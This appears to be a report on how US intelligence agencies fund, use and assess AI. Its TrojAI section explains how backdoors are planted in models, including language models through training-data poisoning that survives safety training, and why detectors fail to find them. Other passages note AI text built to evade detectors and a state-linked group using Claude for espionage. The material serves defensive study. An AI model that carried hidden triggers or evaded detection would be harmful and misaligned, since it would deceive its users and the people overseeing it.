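IARPA next had teams combine human judgments with computer models in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which began in 2017. The Good Judgment Project had no statistical models for most of its questions, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, and volunteers can only research so many questions. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, 2023) reports on one of the hybrid systems, SAGE, which 1,085 people used to forecast 398 questions over eight months. SAGE was more accurate than a system that used people alone, and skilled forecasters did better when they could see the machine's forecast.

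These methods were accurate, but they did not come into regular use, and the prediction market closed around 2020. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed national security officials about why the agencies had not made crowd forecasts part of their reporting. The officials described bureaucratic politics, policymakers with little interest in probabilities, and colleagues who did not know what the systems could do. A better algorithm would not fix these problems. IARPA had tested the forecasts' accuracy but apparently paid much less attention to whether anyone would read them.

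A revival could now face a legal problem as well. The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would ban intelligence staff from prediction markets that relate to secret information they have seen. The Senate Intelligence Committee's explanation of the bill mentions no exception for an official internal market, though the ban is presumably aimed at people who bet for profit.

Matheny led IARPA from 2015 to 2018, and Stacey Dixon succeeded him. Matheny brought the agency's focus on forecasting and emerging technology to his later work in AI policy. He founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI and national security, and served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He joined the Biden White House in 2021 as a technology and security adviser and became head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, in 2022.

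### Finding sabotaged models

IARPA's TrojAI program looked for trojans, also called backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in an AI model. The model works normally until its input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests rarely reveal the trojan. In an early demonstration, researchers built an image classifier that misread a stop sign when the sign had a simple mark on it.

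An attacker can plant a trojan by adding false examples to the training data or by changing the finished model directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which poisoning just 0.1 percent of a language model's initial training data was enough for the effects of three of the four kinds of attack tested to survive later safety training.

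IARPA announced the program in February 2019 and started it in 2020. It focused on finished models because organizations often get models from vendors or public repositories and cannot see how they were trained.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests in rounds. For each round, the testers built models, some clean and some with trojans. They published one set with the answers, so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept another set secret. Each team sent its detector to NIST as a self-contained program. NIST ran it on the secret models with no internet connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard.

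The teams never received the secret models, because a person could have found a problem by studying a model's answers, and IARPA wanted to know whether software could do that alone. NIST also ran the detectors on the published models. If a detector did much better on those than on the secret set, it had probably learned the quirks of the published models instead of the general signs of a trojan.

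The first rounds used image classifiers. Later ones added text, object detection, malware analysis and, in April 2024, large language models. The teams developed two main approaches:

- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model, without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when there are similar models to compare. In large models the trojan's traces are too faint.
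- Trigger inversion works backward to find the trigger. For an image classifier, the software can search for the smallest change that makes the model assign every picture to one category, such as "speed limit". If one category needs a much smaller change than the others, the model may contain a trojan. This takes far more computing, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the competition.

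Both approaches had trouble outside the setting the teams designed them for. Detectors for images often failed on text, and moving to a new kind of model took a lot of extra work. The teams also found "natural trojans", which nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a deliberate trigger. Flagging such a model identifies a real weakness but doesn't prove that anyone tampered with it.

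In 2024, IARPA added rounds on removing trojans, since throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. The teams could reduce the threat but could not be sure that a repaired model was clean.

Triggers were hardest to find in language models. A search can adjust an image in small steps towards a trigger, but it can only change text by whole words or word pieces. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-piece triggers. A trigger can also be an idea or the course of a conversation rather than a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that these attacks make traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible.

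Even a detector with a good test score could be hard to use because real trojans are probably rare. If one model in 1,000 had a trojan and a detector were right 90 percent of the time on both clean and altered models, it would wrongly flag about 110 clean models for each trojan it caught. An agency could use such a detector to choose models for closer inspection, but not to decide which ones to reject.

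TrojAI produced good public test sets and a clear account of what does not work, but no way to certify a large language model as safe. That makes it harder for the DNI to propose standard AI tests under NSPM-11. Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including checks on where data and models come from, dedicated teams that attack models before deployment, and monitoring afterward.

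### Language models, authorship and argument

BENGAL, one of three newer programs that deal with text, studies weaknesses of large language models that matter to intelligence agencies, such as false statements, bias and failure to keep track of sources. Its teams look for ways to detect and reduce these faults, or to work safely with models that still have them.

HIATUS tries to identify authors by their writing style in a way that a person can check. It also tries to do the reverse, rewriting a text to hide its author, which could protect a source. The same methods can help spot machine-written text. In related research, Rafael Rivera Soto and colleagues found in 2025 that language models trained to fool ordinary detectors still had a recognizable style. When the researchers also disguised that style, no detector they tried could reliably recognize a single sample. Detection became possible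 again with more samples from the same source, so it may be more realistic to identify a machine-run account than a single machine-written message.

REASON is meant to help analysts make better arguments. Its software suggests evidence missing from a draft report and points out strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning, while the analyst stays responsible for the conclusion. The quality of an argument is harder to score than a forecast, because a report can turn out right or wrong regardless of how well it was argued. IARPA does not appear to have published overall test results for BENGAL, HIATUS or REASON.

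### Other programs

The table covers IARPA's other main AI-related programs. A blank means the program has no well-documented public result, possibly because the result is classified.

| Program | Aim | Best documented result |
|---|---|---|
| Janus | Recognize faces in everyday photos and video | Public test set of 3,531 people |
| BRIAR | Recognize people from far away or above | Over 1,300 hours of video of about 1,000 people |
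| Odin | Detect disguises and fake biometrics | |
| DIVA | Detect activities across many cameras | Over 9,300 hours of video, 144 of them labeled |
| Functional Map of the World | Identify what buildings and land are used for | Over 1 million labeled satellite images |
| SMART | Track construction and other change from space | |
| CORE3D | Build 3D models from satellite images | Public data covering about 100 square km of two US cities |
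| WRIVA | Build realistic site models from very few images | |
| Babel | Search speech in less-studied languages | Speech collections in 25 languages |
| MATERIAL | Search foreign speech and text in English | |
| BETTER | Extract events from text across languages | Four labeled text collections |
| Open Source Indicators | Forecast unrest and disease from public data | System that forecast the rise and fall of Brazil's June 2013 protests |
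| Mercury | Forecast similar events from foreign intercepts | |
| FUSE | Spot emerging technologies in papers and patents | |
| CREATE | Help groups reason through evidence | |
| FOCUS | Improve judgments about what might have happened | |
| MICrONS | Map brain circuits to inspire better AI | Map of a cubic millimeter of mouse brain, with over 200,000 cells |
| KRNS | Learn how the brain represents meaning | Software that inferred the meaning of sentences from brain scans |
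| HAYSTAC | Model normal human movement to spot anomalies | |
| SAILS | Stop models from leaking their training data | |

### The surveillance objection

Civil liberties groups object most to the recognition programs. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union released records from a lawsuit against the FBI, which showed that FBI scientists had helped with Janus. The Washington Post reported that a Pentagon office received a search tool called Horus, which used Janus technology. The groups worry that software able to recognize unwilling people from street cameras or drones would let the government follow them through public places. BRIAR adds to this worry because it is meant to recognize people by face, body and gait from hundreds of meters away.

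IARPA says agencies need BRIAR for counterterrorism, protecting troops and infrastructure, and border security. The researchers collected their data from volunteers who had agreed to take part. These are reasonable defenses of the research's purpose and methods, but they do not determine how the results will be used. IARPA hands its results to agencies that operate under their own rules, and border security in particular can involve many Americans. Limits on use would have to come from Congress or from the agencies that receive the software.

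### What reached analysts

Government Executive reported in 2017 that 70 percent of IARPA's work transferred successfully to agencies. Matheny thought that was too high and wanted about 50 percent, because such a high rate suggested that IARPA was choosing easy problems. His reasoning makes sense for a research funder, but the figure only measures whether agencies took the work, and analysts may never have used it.

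A few practical uses of IARPA's research are public. Trajectory Magazine credits an IARPA-supported research effort with alerting US health officials to the West African Ebola outbreak. Horus reached the Pentagon, and intelligence staff used the prediction market for about a decade. The evidence for IARPA's effect on science is much stronger, because researchers anywhere can download its datasets and check the published results. Secrecy explains some of this difference, but a tool can also work, reach the agencies and still fall out of use, as the prediction market did.

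IARPA's current leaders are trying to get research to users faster. Russell Miller became director in December 2025 and is leading the agency's transition within "ODNI 2.0", according to IARPA's *Leadership*. In April 2026, IARPA opened five AI programs under a new scheme, the Emerging Technology Accelerator (IARPA, 2026). One of them, COSMIC, would combine commercial satellite data with public location information and use AI agents to answer analysts' questions. Another, DECIPHER, would detect slang and coded language and track how its meaning changes. The scheme uses flexible contracts meant to speed up awards and attract companies that do not usually work for the government, according to *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026).

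In July IARPA also launched a Solutions Marketplace, where companies and researchers submit finished or nearly finished technology. Assessors review submissions every 30 days, and agencies were due to get access to the first accepted products in September. The marketplace could help with the long-standing problem of good research going unused. It also brings IARPA's work closer to that of In-Q-Tel and the agencies' own purchasing offices, which already look for commercial technology.

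The risk is that IARPA will fund less research that takes years to produce results. It announced TrojAI when language models were still weak and few agencies used them, and the final report came out seven years later. A program that has to deliver quickly would probably not have started so early. IARPA is also making this change while its parent office shrinks. In July 2026 the acting DNI, Bill Pulte, announced a 30 percent cut in ODNI's staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). IARPA's share of the cut does not appear to be public.

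The Senate bill would have IARPA study how the agencies' own use of AI could accidentally escalate a conflict, and what new weaknesses appear when hostile AI systems interact with American ones. IARPA would have to report its findings to the congressional intelligence committees.

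## What the threat assessments say about AI

The Annual Threat Assessment is the best regular record of what US agencies will say in public about foreign AI. Its forecasts are the intelligence community's most widely read, but they often include neither a probability nor a deadline. That makes them harder to check afterwards than the forecasts in IARPA's tournament, which included both.

### How an assessment is made

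By custom, DNIs presented a "Worldwide Threat Assessment" to Congress each year. They didn't present one publicly in 2020, and that December Congress required the report by law. The National Intelligence Council, ODNI's group of senior analysts, prepares the text with all the intelligence community's elements, and the DNI presents it at open hearings alongside the heads of the largest agencies.

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) came out on March 18 and draws on information up to March 14. It deals mainly with the year ahead and covers topics from fentanyl to antisatellite weapons. The report is a little over 30 pages long, and about one page is on AI.

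The evidence stays classified, and the Council offers to tell policymakers more in private. The public therefore gets the conclusions that the agencies could agree on, without the sources or most of the disagreements. Readers also can't easily tell why a passage has changed since the year before, because the analysts may have new intelligence or the DNI may have new priorities. Analysts may still be concerned about a threat that the report no longer mentions.

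When analysts estimate how likely something is, they are supposed to use standard words, which an ODNI directive on analytic standards (ICD 203) ties to ranges:

| Standard words | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
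| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst's confidence in a judgment is separate from the likelihood of the event. Confidence is high, moderate or low depending on the quality of the sources and reasoning, so an analyst can have high confidence that an event has only about an even chance of happening.

The AI passages seldom use this vocabulary. The 2025 edition uses it in four judgments that involve AI. The AI section of the 2026 edition uses none of it, only phrases such as "has the potential to", which commit the analysts to very little. Neither edition gives a confidence level for any judgment about AI.

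### The AI passages from 2019 to 2026

In January 2019 Dan Coats warned the Senate that a global AI race would probably produce capable systems for particular jobs, and that people would trust them with more and more decisions. He thought interactions between such systems could cause surprises in battle or in markets. He also expected adversaries to try using deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) in influence campaigns against the United States.

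From 2021 to 2023, the reports mostly treated AI as one of several emerging technologies. The 2021 report listed it among the technologies that Beijing considered critical to its military and economic future. The 2023 report warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than governments and companies could set norms.

Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, became prominent in ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024), the first edition written after a full year of public use of ChatGPT. The analysts wrote that AI was "moving into its industrial age" and expected governments to use generative AI to repress critics abroad. They also repeated the warning about norms, as Taylor (2024) noted in *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*. The table compares this edition with the two that followed.

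| Edition | China's AI aims and capabilities | Military use | Cyberattack | Influence operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI is a priority in China's drive to become a science and technology superpower | China is researching AI for missile guidance, finding targets and autonomous systems | AI could design computer viruses | China is experimenting with generative AI, and Russia is making deepfakes |
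| 2025 | China "almost certainly" has a strategy to displace the US as the most influential AI power by 2030 | China is pursuing "intelligent weapons", and Russia has used AI against drones in Ukraine | China's military "probably" plans to use language models to help attack networks | China used AI-made news anchors, and Russia is making deepfakes |
| 2026 | China is "the most capable competitor" and aims to lead by 2030 | AI has already influenced targeting in recent conflicts | AI could "influence" attack and defense | No mention of AI |

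ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) gives the most specific account of AI in China. The analysts described a boom in Chinese generative models and judged that Chinese firms already led the world in voice and image recognition, video analysis, and mass surveillance. China could make advanced 7-nanometer chips with older equipment, but the analysts expected it to struggle to make good ones in large numbers without the most advanced machines.

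China's government had already announced the 2030 goal in a 2017 plan to become the world's main center of AI innovation by that year. The analysts judged that China meant it and had a real strategy behind it. They did not estimate whether China would succeed.

In the 2026 assessment, AI moved to the front of a new chapter on technology, which comes before the chapters on military, space and cyber threats. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI in this edition as a force that shapes all the other threats. That description fits the AI section, where ODNI's argument covers industry, war, weapons design and intelligence analysis. But elsewhere in the report, AI appears only in the foreword, in a point about surveillance and targeting in future wars, and in a remark that China wants to depend less on US technology. The passages on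 terrorism, biological weapons and North Korea do not mention it.

The cyber section does not mention AI either, which is surprising because Anthropic had reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude model to carry out most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. When Tulsi Gabbard presented the report, she did say that AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats and will help defenders as well as attackers (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). Her example was a data-extortion operation in August 2025 against governments, health services and religious institutions. Defense One called this operation "China-run", but Gabbard's published statements name no country. Her description matches a case that Anthropic had attributed to a cybercriminal.

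Gabbard's remarks changed slightly from one audience to the next. The prepared text in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) includes China's 2030 aim. She left it out when she spoke to the Senate committee, but *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026) shows that she restored it in the House a day later. Nothing suggests that the analysts changed their minds between the two appearances, so small differences like this are weak evidence of a change in the assessment.

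The 2026 edition also warns about AI itself. ODNI calls it "essential" that humans keep control of the machines, and Gabbard told both committees that machines might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Neither statement explains how this could happen or how likely it is, and both read more like policy positions than intelligence judgments. NSPM-11 has since directed the DNI to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI, so the next edition may cover AI in more detail.

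### AI in the 2024 election

The most detailed public work on AI in influence operations came from ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated intelligence on covert foreign attempts to sway American opinion. Congress provided for the center in 2019, and ODNI opened it in 2022. The center published a series of short updates before the 2024 election, including one about AI on September 23, 2024.

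Russia had produced the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video. Its operators mainly wanted to help Donald Trump and damage Kamala Harris. Intelligence officials also said that Russians had altered videos of Harris's speeches.

Iranian operators used AI to write social media posts and articles for fake news websites, in English and Spanish. They targeted voters on both sides with divisive subjects such as the war in Gaza. In August, OpenAI had closed a set of Iranian accounts doing this kind of work and found that most of the posts got few or no likes or shares.

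China used AI to improve its image abroad and to inflame arguments among Americans, but the center did not see China using AI to change the election result. The center cited AI-generated news anchors and fake accounts that had AI-generated profile pictures and posted about drugs, immigration and abortion. ODNI repeated these examples in the 2025 threat assessment.

The center called AI an "accelerant" for influence operations but "not yet a revolutionary influence tool". AI helped foreign operators write faster and in better English. To do serious damage, they would have to get around the restrictions in commercial models without being noticed, build good models of their own, and get the results to the right people. The center judged that they were behind on all three.

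Later events mostly support that judgment. Just before the vote, US agencies attributed to Russia a video in which a man falsely claimed to be a Haitian immigrant voting several times in Georgia. The video was staged and did not need AI. Iran's most serious known operation was also old-fashioned. According to ODNI, an officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into the email account of someone with informal ties to Trump's campaign, used it to send deceptive emails to people inside the campaign, and tried to get journalists to publish the stolen material.

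The center measured how much AI helped people make propaganda, not how many voters believed it. US intelligence agencies do not generally study American opinion. "Accelerant" is therefore a judgment about producing propaganda, and it applied to the models of 2024. The part about poor English and slow writing is probably out of date, since a free model can now produce fluent text in any major language.

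No later update revised the judgment, because Gabbard closed the center in August 2025 as part of her reorganization and moved its core work to other parts of ODNI. ODNI argued that the center duplicated other offices and that the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing free speech. The free speech charge is hard to reconcile with the 2024 updates, which described foreign operations and contained no instructions for platforms to remove content. The duplication argument is stronger, because the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also dealt with foreign interference. But both agencies were cutting back their election work in 2025, which reduced the overlap.

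### What the 2026 edition left out

Seven months later, the 2026 threat assessment did not mention foreign interference in US elections or AI-generated disinformation. It mentioned disinformation only once, in a list of Russia's tools.

Defense One contrasts this with the March 2024 hearing, where the State Department's intelligence chief said that generative AI would lower the barrier to election interference. CIA director William Burns described AI-generated videos meant to inspire lone attackers, and Avril Haines said Russia was using AI in its influence work on Ukraine. The article connects the agencies' silence in 2026 to a wider campaign by the administration and its party, which had pressed social media companies to stop moderating content and closed a State Department office that tracked foreign propaganda. On this reading, the agencies dropped the subject because it had become politically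 unwelcome.

Gabbard gave a different account of the report's scope. She told the Senate that it followed the priorities in the President's National Security Strategy, beginning with threats to the homeland, and conveyed the intelligence community's assessment, not her own opinions. ODNI adds in the foreword that readers should be "cautious about thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens us". A short report has to leave things out, and ODNI may have thought that the 2024 election had shown AI disinformation to be a modest threat.

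This explains the order of the report better than it explains the omission. Foreign interference in an American election is a threat to the homeland by any ordinary meaning. The 2025 edition, produced under the same President and DNI, covered it, including Russia's interest in casting doubt on US elections. The timing is also awkward because the report was supposed to cover the year ahead, which in 2026 included the November midterm elections.

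Still, there is no public evidence that anyone removed a passage the analysts had written. The center's closing could have led to the omission without an order, because it left fewer people whose job was to write about the subject. The classified version may also cover it. A declassified outline of that version would settle most of the dispute without exposing any sources.

An article in The National Interest (2026) praised the report's cyber analysis as sharper than the administration's own strategy documents. But it criticized the agencies for hedging on specific cyber operations already under way, which are the threats that companies could do most about.

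### The view to 2040

The National Intelligence Council has also looked much further ahead. In 2021 it published *Global Trends 2040*, the seventh in a series that had appeared about every four years since 1997. The report describes slow-moving forces, including technology, and then five possible worlds rather than a single predicted future. These range from a revival of democracy to a food crisis that forces countries to cooperate.

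*Global Trends 2040* expected AI to improve almost every part of life by 2040, including medicine, transport and education, while disrupting jobs and making surveillance easier. It also warned that synthetic media made in real time could distort reality on a scale that "dwarfs current disinformation challenges". Much of this looks sensible five years on, but the report seems to have underestimated the pace, since several of the uses it discussed for 2040 were ordinary by 2026.

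There may be no later edition to correct it, because Gabbard's reorganization also closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the series. ODNI said it closed the group because a draft of the next edition broke the rules of analysis to promote a political agenda. ODNI has not published the draft, so outsiders cannot judge whether this accusation was fair.

### Theft of AI technology

Another part of ODNI, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, warns companies and universities about foreign spies. In October 2021 it named AI as one of five fields it would focus on protecting, along with semiconductors, quantum technology, biotechnology and autonomous systems. Its officials thought these fields might decide whether the United States remained a superpower. They described how China and Russia acquire technology through hacking and recruited insiders, but also through legal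 routes such as investments and research partnerships. In July 2024 the center and its partners warned start-ups that some foreign investors hide where their money comes from, or ask for sensitive data and then walk away without investing.

The center can advise companies but cannot require them to act. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, supports its warnings about insiders. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with companies in China, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

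In a CNBC interview on October 16, 2026, Jay Clayton called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" and urged companies and agencies to stay vigilant, according to EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026). He was responding to a criminal case against a former OpenAI employee, a Saudi national. Prosecutors allege that the former employee put a recording device in a conference room that an executive used. Clayton said the case pointed to efforts to overtake American AI or keep up with it.

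Clayton, the DNI, went further than the charge when he linked the pending case to foreign competition. Prosecutors accuse the man of intercepting conversations, and as of mid-October they had not charged him with espionage. Clayton may have known more than he could say, but he made the case seem more significant than the public evidence yet supports.

The practical advice is the same whoever was behind the device. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) want AI companies to control more tightly which employees can reach sensitive information. Some companies are also recruiting people who know how spies work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. It also quotes the head of Strider, a firm that sells intelligence on this kind of threat,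 who says states now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. He has an interest in saying so, but the hiring suggests that the companies agree.

### Checking the judgments against events

Scoring a forecast properly requires a probability, a deadline and an event that clearly either happens or does not. Few of the threat assessments' judgments about AI have all three, but some can still be compared with what happened.

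In January 2019, Coats judged that adversaries "probably" would try to use deepfakes or similar technology in influence campaigns against the United States. The 2024 updates show that they did. Because he gave no deadline, the forecast was almost impossible to prove wrong, but in 2019 it was far from obvious that such use would become routine within five years. He did not predict how much effect deepfakes would have.

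**AI and cyberattack (March 2026).** Gabbard's judgment that AI would "likely" accelerate cyber threats looks right so far. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a clear increase since September in attacks that used AI tools, according to CyberScoop. The attacks used familiar methods but were faster and cheaper, which is close to what she described. On December 5 the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide, Newsweek reported.

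The judgment was fairly safe, since attackers were already using AI when she made it. It is also hard to score precisely because "likely" covers anything from 55 to 80 percent. If the judgment counts as correct, its Brier score could be anywhere from 0.08 to about 0.41, where lower is better.

The February 2024 threat assessment said that China "may" try to influence that year's US elections "at some level", as quoted in FEDagent's *Threat Assessment, Cybercrime Report Highlight Risks*. This is too vague to be judged right or wrong, because a single fake account would count as "some level" and "may" allows for the possibility that China would do nothing. Later updates were much more useful because they said that China was not trying to swing the presidential race but was interested in some congressional candidates.

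**China's military and language models (March 2025).** The judgment that China's military "probably" plans to use language models for deception and network attacks includes a probability, but any such plan would be secret. The campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 shows that Chinese state-sponsored hackers use such models, but it does not show that the military ran the campaign. Outsiders therefore still cannot tell whether the judgment was correct.

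The March 2025 and March 2026 threat assessments say that China aims to lead in AI by 2030. This judgment is about what China wants, so it could be correct even if China falls far behind. A more useful forecast would give the chance that a Chinese model will match the best American one on agreed tests by a set date. Analysts could publish that forecast without revealing secrets, and anyone could later check it against the results.
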